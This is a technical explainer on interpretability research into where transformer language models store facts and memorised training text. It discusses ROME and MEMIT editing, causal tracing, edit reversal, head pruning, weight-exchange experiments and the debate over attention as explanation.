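To test their conclusion on the weights, Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It treats $W_{\text{out}}$, the output matrix of one feed-forward layer, as a linear associative memory. The key is the vector of neuron activations at the subject's last token, and the value is what the layer adds to the residual stream at that token.

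Suppose the aim is to make the model place the Space Needle in Paris. ROME first computes a key $k_*$ by averaging the neuron activations at "Needle" over 50 short random texts that end with "Space Needle". It then uses gradient descent to find a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" when the layer outputs it at "Needle". A penalty keeps the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the building doesn't turn into something else. Finally, ROME changes the weights to

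$$\hat{W} = W_{\text{out}} + \frac{(v_* - W_{\text{out}}\,k_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

Here $C$ is the sum of the outer products of other keys with themselves, estimated from Wikipedia text. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$.

The small memory that links France $(1, 0)$ to Paris $(1, 0)$ and Japan $(0.6, 0.8)$ to Tokyo $(0, 1)$ shows why $C$ is there. Suppose an edit should make France return Tokyo. The memory currently returns $(1, 0.6)$ for France, so the output has to change by $(-1, 0.4)$. Adding the outer product of this change and the France vector would do it, but Japan overlaps with France by 0.6, so its output would change too. With $C$ computed from the two keys, $C^{-1}k_*$ is $(1, -0.75)$, which is at right angles to the Japan vector. The edited matrix is

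$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.75 \\ 1 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

which returns $(0, 1)$ for France and still returns $(0.6, 1)$ for Japan. A real layer has far more keys than dimensions, so ROME can only keep the total disturbance small.

ROME adds a single outer product, so every row of the added matrix is a multiple of the same vector. According to *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025), this property may help identify the edited layer. Ordinary training doesn't leave such a simple pattern for each fact.

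On a test with 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL answered 99.8% of the edited questions correctly. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6%, so it isn't hard to get a model to give the new answer to the edited question. MEMIT, a later method, inserts many facts at once and spreads the changes over several neighbouring feed-forward layers.

### Whether tracing predicts where editing works

If tracing shows which layer stores a fact, editing that layer should work better than editing others. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. They measured each fact's tracing effect in every layer, restoring the feed-forward outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers separately, and scored each edit by the fraction it achieved of the possible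 increase in the false answer's probability. For example, raising the probability from 0.10 to 0.91 achieves 0.81 of a possible 0.90, for a score of 0.9.

At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, facts with a larger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

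These percentages partly reflect how well ROME works at almost every layer tested. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. Most of the variation therefore probably comes from failures at the last layer, so there is little left for tracing results to predict. But if editing works about equally well at layers 1, 6 and 25, a successful edit at layer 6 is weak evidence that the original fact was stored there.

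Editing works at so many layers because of how ROME chooses $v_*$. It uses gradient descent to find any vector that makes the rest of the model output the false answer, so the edited layer only has to write something at the subject that later attention heads will carry to the final position. Editing the last layer presumably fails because no attention layer comes after it.

The edit doesn't have to remove the original fact either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model's other components give "Seattle" a logit 4 points above "Paris". An edit that adds 10 points to "Paris" reverses the order even if every component that supported "Seattle" still does. Dugan and colleagues could draw a stronger conclusion from replacing a feed-forward layer because they had left the rest of their small transformer little opportunity to store the facts.

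Hase and colleagues also tried an editing task closer to tracing, in which an edit had to restore the correct answer after noise was added to the subject. Tracing results predicted the edit's success to some extent, but the choice of layer still predicted it much better. Removing an association from one layer would be stronger evidence that it is stored there if the model could then no longer answer any question that depends on it but kept its other knowledge.

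### Differences between model families

The early tracing results came from GPT-style models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) compared 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families, with up to 14 billion weights. The DeepSeek models were smaller models built on Qwen or LLaMA. For each model, they used 100 facts that it predicted correctly and examined the attention and feed-forward layers at the last token of each fact's subject.

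In causal tracing, GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed the familiar peak in early feed-forward layers, while Qwen-2.5-1.5B and the DeepSeek model built on it had strong effects in early attention layers. In a knockout test, Choe and colleagues zeroed either the attention or the feed-forward output in five consecutive layers. They then repeated Geva and colleagues' comparison of the 50 highest-scoring tokens with Wikipedia text, counting words of similar meaning as matches. Consistent with the tracing results, removing early attention greatly reduced the matches in Qwen and the DeepSeek model.

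However, a third test supported the feed-forward layers in every family. It restored the subject's vector but held one kind of layer in its corrupted state, as Meng and colleagues had done. Choe and colleagues applied it to the layers where tracing effects were most concentrated:

| Model | Effect lost without attention | Effect lost without feed-forward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
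| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0% | 84% |

Choe and colleagues think this test underestimates attention because information can reach the same position by other routes. They conclude that Qwen models store many of their facts in early attention layers.

The three results also fit an explanation in which early attention gathers information and feed-forward layers look up the fact. Restoring attention's output would help because the feed-forward layers would get the right input again, and removing it would hurt because they would get the wrong input. Once the experimenter has restored the subject's vector, the transformer would no longer need attention to assemble it, but would still need the feed-forward layers to look up the fact.

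Choe and colleagues found the same difference between families for single-token subjects, so gathering the rest of a name cannot fully explain it. Attention at such a subject could still bring in earlier words of the prompt, including the relation, or it could apply an association stored in its own OV matrices. None of the three tests can distinguish these possibilities, because they all change activations without examining what the matrices contain.

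The difference doesn't exactly match model family either. LLaMA-3.2-3B depended on early attention in the knockout test, and GPT-2 Large showed early attention effects in tracing. Choe and colleagues compared the models' feed-forward width, number of heads, type of attention and vocabulary size, but none of these explained the pattern. Differences in training may also contribute.

*Balancing Knowledge Updates* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-7B using 1,000 prompts. Feed-forward effects were strongest in the middle layers at the last token of the subject. Attention effects were strongest in roughly the first five layers, at the middle and last tokens of the subject. A model would also combine the parts of a name in these layers and at these tokens.

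They then edited attention and feed-forward weights together. Their method, IntAttn-Edit, treats the attention output matrix $W_O$ as an associative memory whose key is the mixture of values that the heads have collected. For both kinds of layer, it uses the same update as MEMIT:

$$\Delta = R\,K_1^\top M^{-1}$$

The columns of $K_1$ are the keys of the new facts, and the columns of $R$ are the differences between the wanted and current outputs for those keys. Like $C$ in ROME, $M$ sums the outer product of each key with itself, over the new keys and a large sample of keys whose outputs should stay the same. IntAttn-Edit multiplies the attention update by $\alpha$ and the feed-forward update by $1 - \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is attention's share of the total tracing effect. The value of $\alpha$ was 0.3 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.1 for Mistral-7B.

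With 500 edits from a standard question set, joint editing succeeded in 92.1% of cases in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 91.1% for MEMIT. In Mistral-7B, the rates were 86.2% and 83.6%. The improvement was smaller in Qwen, although tracing gave attention three times the share there that it did in Mistral. If the improvement came from updating facts in attention, it should have been larger in Qwen. Joint editing also makes smaller changes to more matrices, which could help wherever the original facts are. As with ROME, the successful edits show that attention weights can hold an inserted association, but not that training had put the original one there.

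### Minimal computation paths

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for a minimal set of layers that must process the subject before the model can answer. This differs from looking for one layer that retrieves the fact, which the peak that tracing usually produces can encourage. They used 2,000 prompts for each of two models, LLaMA 3.1 8B, with 32 layers, and Qwen3 8B, with 36. Their main example is the prompt about Angela Merkel's mother tongue.

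The first step is an operation called *lock*, which copies the subject's vectors from one layer into all later layers, so that no later layer can change them. The path ends at the earliest layer where the vectors can be locked and the model still answers "German".

A second operation, *isolate*, tests whether the model can skip some of the layers before that point. It uses a second prompt with a different answer, such as one about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. The experimenter chooses which layers will process Merkel's vectors, and each passes its output directly to the next chosen layer. In the skipped layers, the experimenter replaces Merkel's vectors with those for Gates. If the model still answers "German", it didn't need the skipped layers to process Merkel.

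A greedy search combines the two operations. From the subject's embedding, it makes the longest jump that preserves the correct answer, then repeats this from the layer it has reached. It stops once locking the latest output gives the correct answer. In the example, locking works from layer 9. Jumping from the embedding into layer 5 produces "English" instead of "German", but jumping into layer 4 works. The longest successful jump from there leads to layer 8.

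To find an alternative path, Hochman and colleagues repeated the search without requiring it to end at the earliest possible layer. The averages were:

| Measurement | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer needed in the main path | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Length of the main path, counting the embedding | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Main paths that skip at least one layer | 33% | 79% |
| Prompts with a different alternative path | 80% | 83% |
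| Length of the alternative path | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| Last layer needed in the alternative path | 13.9 | 18.1 |

Nearly all main paths needed several layers to retrieve the answer. The paths in Qwen often had gaps, but two-thirds of the paths in LLaMA had none. In about a third of the prompts, a path made from the start of the main path and the end of the alternative path also worked.

The final vector was often not enough to preserve the answer, even when it was held fixed in all later layers. When Hochman and colleagues replaced the subject's vectors in all the earlier layers with those from the other prompt, LLaMA no longer gave the answer in 44.5% of cases and Qwen in 56.1%. Later positions had apparently already used information from intermediate layers. In half of LLaMA's main paths, at least one layer had to pass correct information about the subject to later positions as well as prepare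 it for the next layer.

The search results depend partly on how the experimenter treats the skipped layers. Hochman and colleagues repeated the search using the latest vector from the path instead of the vectors from the other prompt. The path lengths barely changed, but alternative paths in LLaMA ended at layer 17.7 on average instead of 13.9. The number of processing steps is therefore more reliable than the depth of the alternative path.

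Hochman and colleagues don't know whether models use the alternative paths in normal runs. The paths could be leftovers from training that work only when an experimenter forces information through them. But a greedy search misses many combinations of layers, so there may be more working paths than it found.

Hochman and colleagues conclude that models spread each fact over several layers, but the experiment doesn't fully support this. A layer may be necessary because it supplies part of the fact, or because it converts the subject's vector into a form that another layer can use. Each step also includes both attention and feed-forward processing, so a path doesn't show which contributed. The end of the path may not be where "German" becomes available either, because *Lock* stops changes only at the subject. The locked vector might just identify Merkel well enough for a head or feed-forward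 layer at a later position to supply her language. They could recover the subject's full name from vectors on only 13% of LLaMA's main paths and 9% of Qwen's, but this is weak evidence that the vectors don't identify the subject, because a vector can identify someone without containing a name that this method can read.

Redundant paths might explain why tracing doesn't predict where editing works. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit succeeds when it changes a necessary step in the processing, whether or not that step stores the fact. This would explain why edits work in early layers better than it would explain why ROME works near the end of GPT-J, where the edit may outweigh the original answer.

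### What remains after an edit

If an edit outweighs the original answer without erasing it, some prompts should bring that answer back. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) calls such edits superficial. In its example, an edited model gives the new name when asked to complete "The President of the United States is". When the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" comes first in the prompt, the model returns to its original answer, Joe Biden.

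Xie and colleagues tested seven editing methods with three kinds of opening text: a Wikipedia summary of the original answer, a repetition of that answer, and a question containing it. With the Wikipedia summary, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct returned to the original answer in 55% of cases after ROME, 53% after MEMIT and 73% after AlphaEdit. The tests used only cases in which such an opening had already caused an edit by ROME, MEMIT or a third method to fail, so these figures aren't failure rates for edits in general.

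The original answer mostly returned through later attention layers. Xie and colleagues set the output of heads that strongly promoted it to zero. After ROME edits, this lowered the original answer's average probability from 57.2% to 35.6% and raised the new answer's from 16.5% to 20.7%. They also split each head's output matrix into directions and found that a few directions accounted for much of the head's support for the original answer. In one head, the top 5% of directions combined placed the original answer among the five highest-scoring tokens in 51% of cases, and the new answer in 6%.

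Xie and colleagues take this as evidence that these directions contain the original knowledge. But all three kinds of opening text contain the original answer, so the heads may be copying it from the prompt. A head that copies "Biden" would also need output directions that can write it. Copying also fits their finding that, in the earlier layers, the original answer consistently ranked below the new one in the subject's vector, so the opening text doesn't seem to bring back the original fact there. An opening that cues the original fact without naming the answer would be a better test.

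Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, recovered original answers without adding anything to the prompt. They trained one mask that sets selected weights in an edited feed-forward matrix to zero, using 3,000 ROME edits, and then applied it to 1,700 edits of other facts. They ran a similar experiment with MEMIT. An edit counted as reversed if the original answer became more likely than the inserted one:

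| Model | Weights removed (ROME) | New edits reversed (ROME) | New edits reversed (MEMIT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 74% |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 68% | 70% |

Without the mask, the edited models preferred the original answer in at most 7.2% of cases. The mask also reversed ROME edits to types of relation it hadn't been trained on, 77% of them in GPT-2 XL and 59% in LLaMA. The same mask works for many unrelated facts, so it can't be supplying their answers. Information about the original answers must have survived in the edited models, even though ROME and MEMIT had almost always changed the models' outputs.

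Holmov and colleagues attribute successful edits to "overattention", meaning that later layers attend too strongly to the inserted signal. In GPT-2 XL, ROME made the edited layer's contribution to the answer 35 times larger than normal, and the contributions of later attention layers also rose. The mask removed these increases. But a head's contribution depends on both its attention weights and the vector it reads, so it can rise because the signal is stronger, even if the attention weights stay the same. The measurements therefore show that attention carries the inserted answer forward, but not that the heads attend to it more.

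Applying the mask while ROME was making new edits reduced their success rate from 98% to 38%. Holmov and colleagues conclude that ROME needs the weights selected by the mask. Some of the drop could come from disabling any tenth of the layer's weights, and a random mask of the same size would help measure that effect. ROME can sometimes work without the selected weights, since 38% of the edits still succeeded.

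The reversals don't show where the original facts survived. The facts may be in other layers, as Hochman and colleagues' alternative paths would suggest. They may also be in the edited matrix, because ROME adds an outer product to the original weights without deleting them, and the mask leaves about 90% of the matrix in place.

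## Where memorised training text is held

Language models can reproduce some of their training text word for word. Given the opening of a widely copied legal notice, a model may continue it exactly for dozens of tokens. Researchers have searched for these passages in the weights with many of the methods they use to locate facts. Some experiments point to attention and others to feed-forward layers.

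### What counts as memorised

The usual test for verbatim memorisation is k-extractability. A training passage is k-extractable if the model, given the passage's first $k$ tokens, reproduces the next $k$ exactly under greedy decoding (always choosing the most probable token). Common values of $k$ are 32 and 50, and some studies use a prompt longer than the continuation.

Recalling a fact like Merkel's mother tongue takes one correct token, while reciting a passage takes many in a row. If a model predicts each token with 99% accuracy and its errors are independent, it completes 50 tokens without a mistake about 61% of the time. At 95% accuracy, this falls to 8%. A change that barely affects individual predictions can therefore make most passages fail the test.

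Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, could not reproduce 10 to 20% of the passages they sampled from a published list of 32-extractable text, probably because of small numerical differences in hardware and software. The models got only a small fraction of the tokens in those passages wrong.

A model doesn't have to store every token of a memorised passage, because it can predict some of them from general language ability. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, continued training two copies of a Pythia model with 160 million weights. The training data was almost the same for both, but only one copy's data included new passages, inserted at regular intervals. The other copy, the control, still correctly predicted about 25% of the tokens that the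 first had memorised.

Some extractable passages hardly need storing. Huang and colleagues examined passages that a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights could recite even though they seemed rare in its training data. Just over half followed a template whose variable content was already in the prompt. The rest were variants of other text, number sequences or repetitions, and combinations of common patterns. The model could already complete some of these passages before it first saw them in training.

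### Early searches for memorised passages

Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, studied GPT-Neo 125M, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each. They found 442 paragraphs that the model could continue exactly for 50 tokens, and compared them with paragraphs that it could continue for at most 10. For each group, they used gradients to measure how strongly the loss depended on each part of the model. The lower layers had a larger share of the gradient for memorised paragraphs than for the others, although many parts of the model were involved.

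One head in layer 1 stood out, especially its value matrix. It attended mostly to rare words such as "Washington" and "Subscribe", and its attention to a token correlated at −0.97 with the token's frequency. Changing a single distinctive word in the prompt could shorten the exact match from 50 tokens to 5. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model may combine a paragraph's rare words into a signature and use it to look up the rest. In that case, the head would help to identify the paragraph, but the text itself could be stored in other weights.

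They also found that fine-tuning only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients removed the paragraphs at least as well as fine-tuning all the weights, while fine-tuning a random 0.1% did not work. A small set of weights can therefore control whether the model recites a paragraph, but as with edits to facts, this doesn't establish that those weights store it.

Huang and colleagues could test storage more directly because they had two nearly identical models, only one of which had learned the inserted passages. They copied internal vectors from that model into the other, which served as the control. When they copied the last layer's vectors, the control produced the next memorised token in 85% of cases, so the two models' vectors were largely interchangeable.

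For each attention or feed-forward layer, they then asked whether the control's own weights could do the same work as the memorising model's. They compared three success rates. In $p_{\text{out}}$, the control received the layer's output from the memorising model. In $p_{\text{in}}$, it received only the layer's input and computed the output with its own weights. In $p_{\text{none}}$, the layer received neither, though the surrounding vectors still came from the memorising model. The share of the layer's effect that the control's weights could reproduce is

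$$R = \frac{p_{\text{in}} - p_{\text{none}}}{p_{\text{out}} - p_{\text{none}}}$$

If $p_{\text{out}}$ were 60%, $p_{\text{in}}$ 50% and $p_{\text{none}}$ 20%, $R$ would be 0.75, and learning the passage would have changed little about what the layer does. A low $R$ suggests that the layer's weights learned something specific to the passage.

Most attention and feed-forward layers had an $R$ above 0.5, but it was only about 0.3 for the feed-forward parts of layers 1 and 3 and for attention in layers 1 and 4. Huang and colleagues therefore conclude that these components likely store memorised information. This is some of the best evidence that ordinary training can put passage-specific information into attention weights as well as feed-forward weights, but it comes from a small model and concerns only the next token. Moving vectors from a single component almost never made the control produce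 four memorised tokens in a row.

Huang and colleagues report that a model can memorise passages even if its attention patterns don't change after general language training. The model therefore doesn't need to learn new attention patterns to memorise a passage, which agrees with Dong and colleagues' results on untrained query and key matrices. The output-value matrices could still store some of the text.

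### Disabling attention in selected layers

Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, disabled attention in one layer at a time. They used GPT-Neo and Pythia models with 1.3 to 12 billion weights, and 15,000 memorised passages for each family. In the chosen layer, they made every position attend only to itself. The layer's attention output at position $i$ then becomes

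$$a_i = \sum_h W^h_{OV}\, x_i$$

Doing this in any of the early layers of GPT-Neo 1.3B usually made the model produce incoherent text. Doing it in roughly the last quarter of the layers greatly reduced exact recitation but barely changed scores on tests of reasoning and language understanding. The effect was smaller in larger Pythia models.

Menta and colleagues conclude that attention in the deeper layers is mainly responsible for memorisation. But the formula shows that their intervention removes the flow of information between positions in the targeted layer and leaves every output-value matrix in place. If a head's matrix linked one word of a passage to the next, the head could still apply that link at the current token. The experiment therefore shows that recitation depends on information from earlier tokens, but it provides little evidence about whether the heads' weights contain the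 text.

Exact-match tests of recitation are also more sensitive to small errors than multiple-choice tests. One wrong token is enough to fail an exact match, while a multiple-choice score changes only if the model selects a different answer. This may explain some of the difference between recitation and general ability.

These results seem to conflict with the role of the lower layers in GPT-Neo 125M. In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) offer an explanation. They trained image-recognition networks to classify passages by the attention patterns that Pythia models produced while reading them. The most successful grouping had three classes: text that the model hadn't memorised, text that it could mostly guess from the prompt, and text that it had to recall.

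In Pythia 12B, the patterns that identified guessable text were strongest in the lower layers, where they often linked repeated phrases. The patterns that identified recalled text were strongest in the last layers, where each token attended to the few tokens just before it. Dentan and colleagues found that 54% of the paragraphs in Stoehr and colleagues' study were computer code, whose strict syntax makes many tokens predictable. The two studies may therefore have examined different mixtures of guessing and recall. This explanation still needs a direct test, because a pattern that helps a classifier isn't necessarily one the language model depends on.

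### Removing attention heads

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, removed hundreds of heads at once. They gave every head a switch and trained the switches, with all the model's weights fixed, to turn off as many heads as possible without making predictions worse on text from Wikipedia. Switching a head off sets its output to zero. They then counted how many memorised passages the model could still reproduce, and repeated the test with the same number of randomly chosen heads removed:

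| Model and heads removed | Heads left | WikiText perplexity | $k = 16$ | $k = 32$ | $k = 50$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, none | 1,200 | 10.08 | 5,590 | 5,540 | 4,800 |
| GPT-2 XL, selected | 471 | 9.16 | 315 | 473 | 1,103 |
| GPT-2 XL, random | 471 | 146.82 | 140 | 330 | 910 |
| Pythia-2.8B, none | 1,024 | 7.56 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Pythia-2.8B, selected | 628 | 7.32 | 4,726 | 2,875 | 4,770 |
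| Pythia-2.8B, random | 628 | 18.30 | 5,365 | 4,326 | 4,661 |

In GPT-2 XL, removing 61% of the heads prevented 94% of the passages from passing the test at $k = 16$, while predictions on Wikipedia text slightly improved. A model with badly damaged predictions would also fail to recite the passages, but the comparison with random removal shows that removing the selected heads did not cause this general damage.

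The results for random removal also suggest that the selected heads have no special connection to memorised text. Removing random heads reduced recitation about as much, and slightly more in GPT-2 XL. In a second experiment, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro chose heads using LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. This removed a different, smaller set of heads, and recitation still fell sharply. For GPT-2 XL, the counts reported for random removal are identical in the two experiments, although one removed 729 heads and the other 558, so at least one set of counts may be wrong.

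It is less clear how well the pruned models predict other text. The switches were trained to preserve predictions on Wikipedia text, but GPT-2 XL's memorised passages came from web pages. If pruning makes the model worse at predicting web pages in general, it will reproduce fewer memorised passages even if it has lost no stored text. Measuring its predictions on web pages it hadn't memorised would help to show whether this had happened.

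Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro measured the gap between the logits of the two most probable tokens. In GPT-2 XL, removing the selected heads reduced this gap from 7.68 to 3.86 on memorised passages and from 2.02 to 1.76 on others. The gap on memorised text was therefore still fairly large, but a smaller gap makes it easier for a wrong token to rank first somewhere in the generated sequence.

They also found that heads in the complete models were more likely to put over 95% of their attention on one position when the text was memorised. Removing heads narrowed this difference. They describe the link between concentrated attention and recitation as correlational. Predictable text might produce the same pattern, so a fair comparison would need unmemorised passages that are equally easy to predict.

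### Why this doesn't locate the text

The pruning results show that the models need many of their heads to reproduce memorised passages. As with the copying head in the "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit, this doesn't show that the heads hold the text. A feed-forward layer could store the next word of a passage and still need heads to identify the passage and the prompt's position in it.

Some evidence also suggests that suppressed text can remain in a model. Huang and colleagues tested three methods meant to make GPT-Neo 125M forget particular passages. After gradient ascent, which trains the model to make a passage less likely, the model matched an average of 19 tokens of the original 50-token continuation. The longest match rose to 35 tokens when they shifted the start or end of the prompt, and to 31 when they replaced words with similar ones. With two of the three methods, the changed prompts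 increased the share of passages that the model could recite in full from 22% to 56%. Taking the best result from about a thousand prompts favours longer matches, but a model can't produce 50 exact tokens of an ordinary passage by chance.

No similar test exists for the pruned models. In GPT-2 XL, 23% of the passages survived pruning at $k = 50$, compared with 6% at $k = 16$, even though the model had to produce over three times as many tokens. The longer prompt may have given the remaining heads more information to identify the passage. But this is only a hint, because each value of $k$ used a different set of passages and Pythia-2.8B showed no steady rise with $k$.

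### Old feed-forward weights with new attention weights

In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) exchanged trained weights to test where memorised data is stored. They used 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits each, which a model can predict only by memorising them. Each sequence's frequency was inversely proportional to its rank, so some appeared far more often than others. For the exchange, they used a transformer with one attention layer followed by a three-layer feed-forward network.

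A sequence counted as memorised if the model predicted 90% of its bits correctly, averaged over all positions. This criterion differs from k-extractability, and it is stricter than it looks because telling 100,000 sequences apart takes about 17 bits. The model therefore has to guess some of the opening bits, where most of its errors probably occur.

The main experiment had four steps:

1. Nguyen and colleagues trained the model on one set of sequences for 40,000 steps and saved its weights.
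2. They trained it for another 40,000 steps on a completely new set. The final model predicted the new sequences well but had forgotten the old ones.
3. They combined the final model's attention weights with the feed-forward weights saved before the change.
4. They tested this hybrid on the old sequences without any further training.

Restoring the old feed-forward weights to the final model produced a hybrid whose accuracy on the old sequences was above the 50% expected by chance for random bits. The old weights therefore brought back information that the final model could no longer use. This is stronger evidence of storage than pruning provides, because the experimenters changed which weights were present instead of only blocking a computation.

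The result doesn't rule out some storage in attention. The final attention weights developed from the old ones, so they may have kept traces of the old sequences that only the old feed-forward weights could use. The opposite hybrid, with old attention and new feed-forward weights, would help measure this. If it also recovered some of the old sequences, attention would have to hold part of the information.

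In a second experiment, Nguyen and colleagues gave the model 1,000 sequences it had never seen and trained a probe to identify each sequence from the attention output at a single position. The probe was over 80% accurate early in training and kept improving. When it used the feed-forward output instead, its accuracy stayed well below 50% and later declined. Attention had learned a general way to combine earlier bits into a vector that distinguishes one sequence from another. It couldn't have stored these sequences, because the model had never trained on them.

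This general skill also helped the model learn the new set of data more quickly than it had learned the first, and the largest one-layer model memorised some sequences after seeing them once. Nguyen and colleagues call this meta-memorisation. They also froze the attention weights at different points in training and trained only the feed-forward weights on new sequences. The better the attention output distinguished sequences, the better the model learned them. Models with attention weights held at zero failed to memorise the sequences at all.

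So in the same small model, attention was necessary for memorisation, while the feed-forward weights stored at least some of the sequences. But the exchange was done only in one-layer models, where attention acts before any feed-forward processing. In a deep model, later heads receive vectors that earlier feed-forward layers have changed, and those heads could add their own associations.

Random bits also lack much of the complexity of real passages. They have no grammar that a model could use to infer missing words. Many of the heads learned to read from fixed positions, which works well when every sequence starts at the first position, as it does here. A passage in ordinary text can start anywhere, so a language model needs a more flexible way to recognise it.

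### A possible division of work

The pruning and exchange results are compatible if attention identifies the passage and tracks the recent words, while feed-forward layers supply most of the words that the model can't predict from general language ability. Removing attention heads would then stop recitation even if the stored text stayed intact. Restoring old feed-forward weights would bring the text back as long as attention still produced a usable signal.

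Eichin and colleagues found a similar contrast in Pythia models. They measured how closely the update from training on a passage aligned with the change that would improve the model's prediction of that passage. Alignment was higher for memorised passages than for others. The feed-forward layers contributed the largest part of it, and lower layers were the most involved. But most of the weights they found whose removal would stop recitation were in attention. In models with up to 1 billion weights, disabling one attention head was enough to stop it.

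This suggests that the weights that learn a passage can be in different places from the weights that control its recitation. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Eichin and colleagues studied only 64 memorised passages per model and had to estimate parts of the original training updates. Later training may also overwrite an update that improves a prediction. Based on the low values of $R$ that Huang and colleagues found, attention in some layers does seem to learn passage-specific information.

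A better test would combine the two-model design of Huang and colleagues with the exchange of weights by Nguyen and colleagues. An experimenter would start from one checkpoint of a deep language model and train two copies, inserting new passages into the data of only one. The next step would be to build two hybrids and see which can recite the inserted passages:

| Hybrid | If feed-forward weights hold the text | If attention weights hold the text | If the text needs both |
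|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward weights from the memorising copy, everything else from the control | Recites many passages | Recites few | Recites few |
| Attention weights from the memorising copy, everything else from the control | Recites few | Recites many | Recites few |

Both hybrids should still reproduce passages that the model had memorised before the copies separated. If they can't, the exchange itself has damaged the model. Partial storage might never produce a complete passage, so the experimenter should also count individual correct tokens, excluding those that the control already predicts. A third hybrid with only the embeddings from the memorising copy would test whether the embeddings hold some of the text.

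If the attention hybrid reproduces many passages, swapping the query-key and output-value matrices separately would show whether the gain comes from better attention patterns or from associations in the heads' outputs. Pruning can't separate the two because it removes both.

### What courts have decided about copies in weights

In November 2025, courts in Munich and London reached different conclusions on whether a model's weights contain copies of its training material. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, brought by a German music rights society, the Munich Regional Court held that OpenAI's language models contained reproductions of song lyrics, even though the models stored them as numerical parameters. The court's reason was that simple prompts could make the models output the lyrics largely unchanged. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing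 copy" under UK law because its weights did not store the training images. The rulings don't directly contradict each other, because the London case concerned an image generator and a different legal provision. Both were first-instance judgments. The Munich ruling was not final when issued, and the High Court later gave Getty permission to appeal the "infringing copy" ruling.

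## What attention patterns and head outputs reveal

In addition to any information in its weights, attention stores information about the current prompt in cached keys and values. Experimenters can inspect these vectors and measure exactly how much each head attends to each token, so attention seems like a good place to look for the source of an answer.

### The cache as temporary memory

The smallest GPT-2 model has 12 layers, and each layer produces 768 numbers for keys and 768 for values at each position. The key-value cache therefore grows by 18,432 numbers with every token. In the earlier example of a novel in which Angela Merkel grew up speaking Danish, a later head can read "Danish" from the cache. Once the software deletes the cache, the model will probably answer "German" to a new prompt.

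In the first layer, the cached value at "Danish" depends only on that token and its position. In later layers, it also reflects what earlier layers have added, so a head that attends to "Danish" in those layers may pick up information that isn't in the prompt.

### Attention weights and contributions

A high attention weight doesn't mean that a token contributed much to the answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head at the end of the Merkel prompt divides its attention between "Angela" and "Merkel". Its OV matrix turns the vector at "Angela" into a score of 0.2 for "German" and the vector at "Merkel" into a score of 5. Multiplying each score by its attention weight, as in direct logit attribution, gives the third row of this table:

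| | Angela | Merkel |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Score for "German" at full attention | 0.2 | 5 |
| Contribution by position | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Contribution by original word | 0.38 | 0.30 |

A token can receive nearly all of a head's attention and contribute almost nothing to its output because the token's value vector is small. In one example, "Merkel" gets a ninth of the attention that "Angela" gets but contributes almost three times as much. *Order in the Court* (2021), a comparison of explanation methods, cites work that corrects raw attention weights for the size of the value vectors.

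The last row shows the effect of mixing in earlier layers if 2 of the 5 points at "Merkel" come from information that an earlier head copied from "Angela". The first name then contributes $0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 2 = 0.38$ and the surname $0.1 \times 3 = 0.30$, so the order reverses again.

Other heads can cancel a contribution too. If one head reads the position of "Merkel" and raises the score for "German" by 0.5, and a second head reads the same position and lowers the score by 0.5, their combined contribution from that position is zero.

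### The dispute over attention as explanation

In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace argued that attention weights don't explain a model's predictions. They studied recurrent networks, an older design that reads text word by word, with a single attention layer on top. In a typical task, the network judged whether a film review was positive, and the attention weights seemed to show which words had determined its judgment.

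Jain and Wallace found that attention weights correlated poorly with other measures of importance, such as gradients. They could also often find very different attention weights that barely changed the prediction. They argued that the original weights can't explain a prediction if the network would make the same one while attending to other words.

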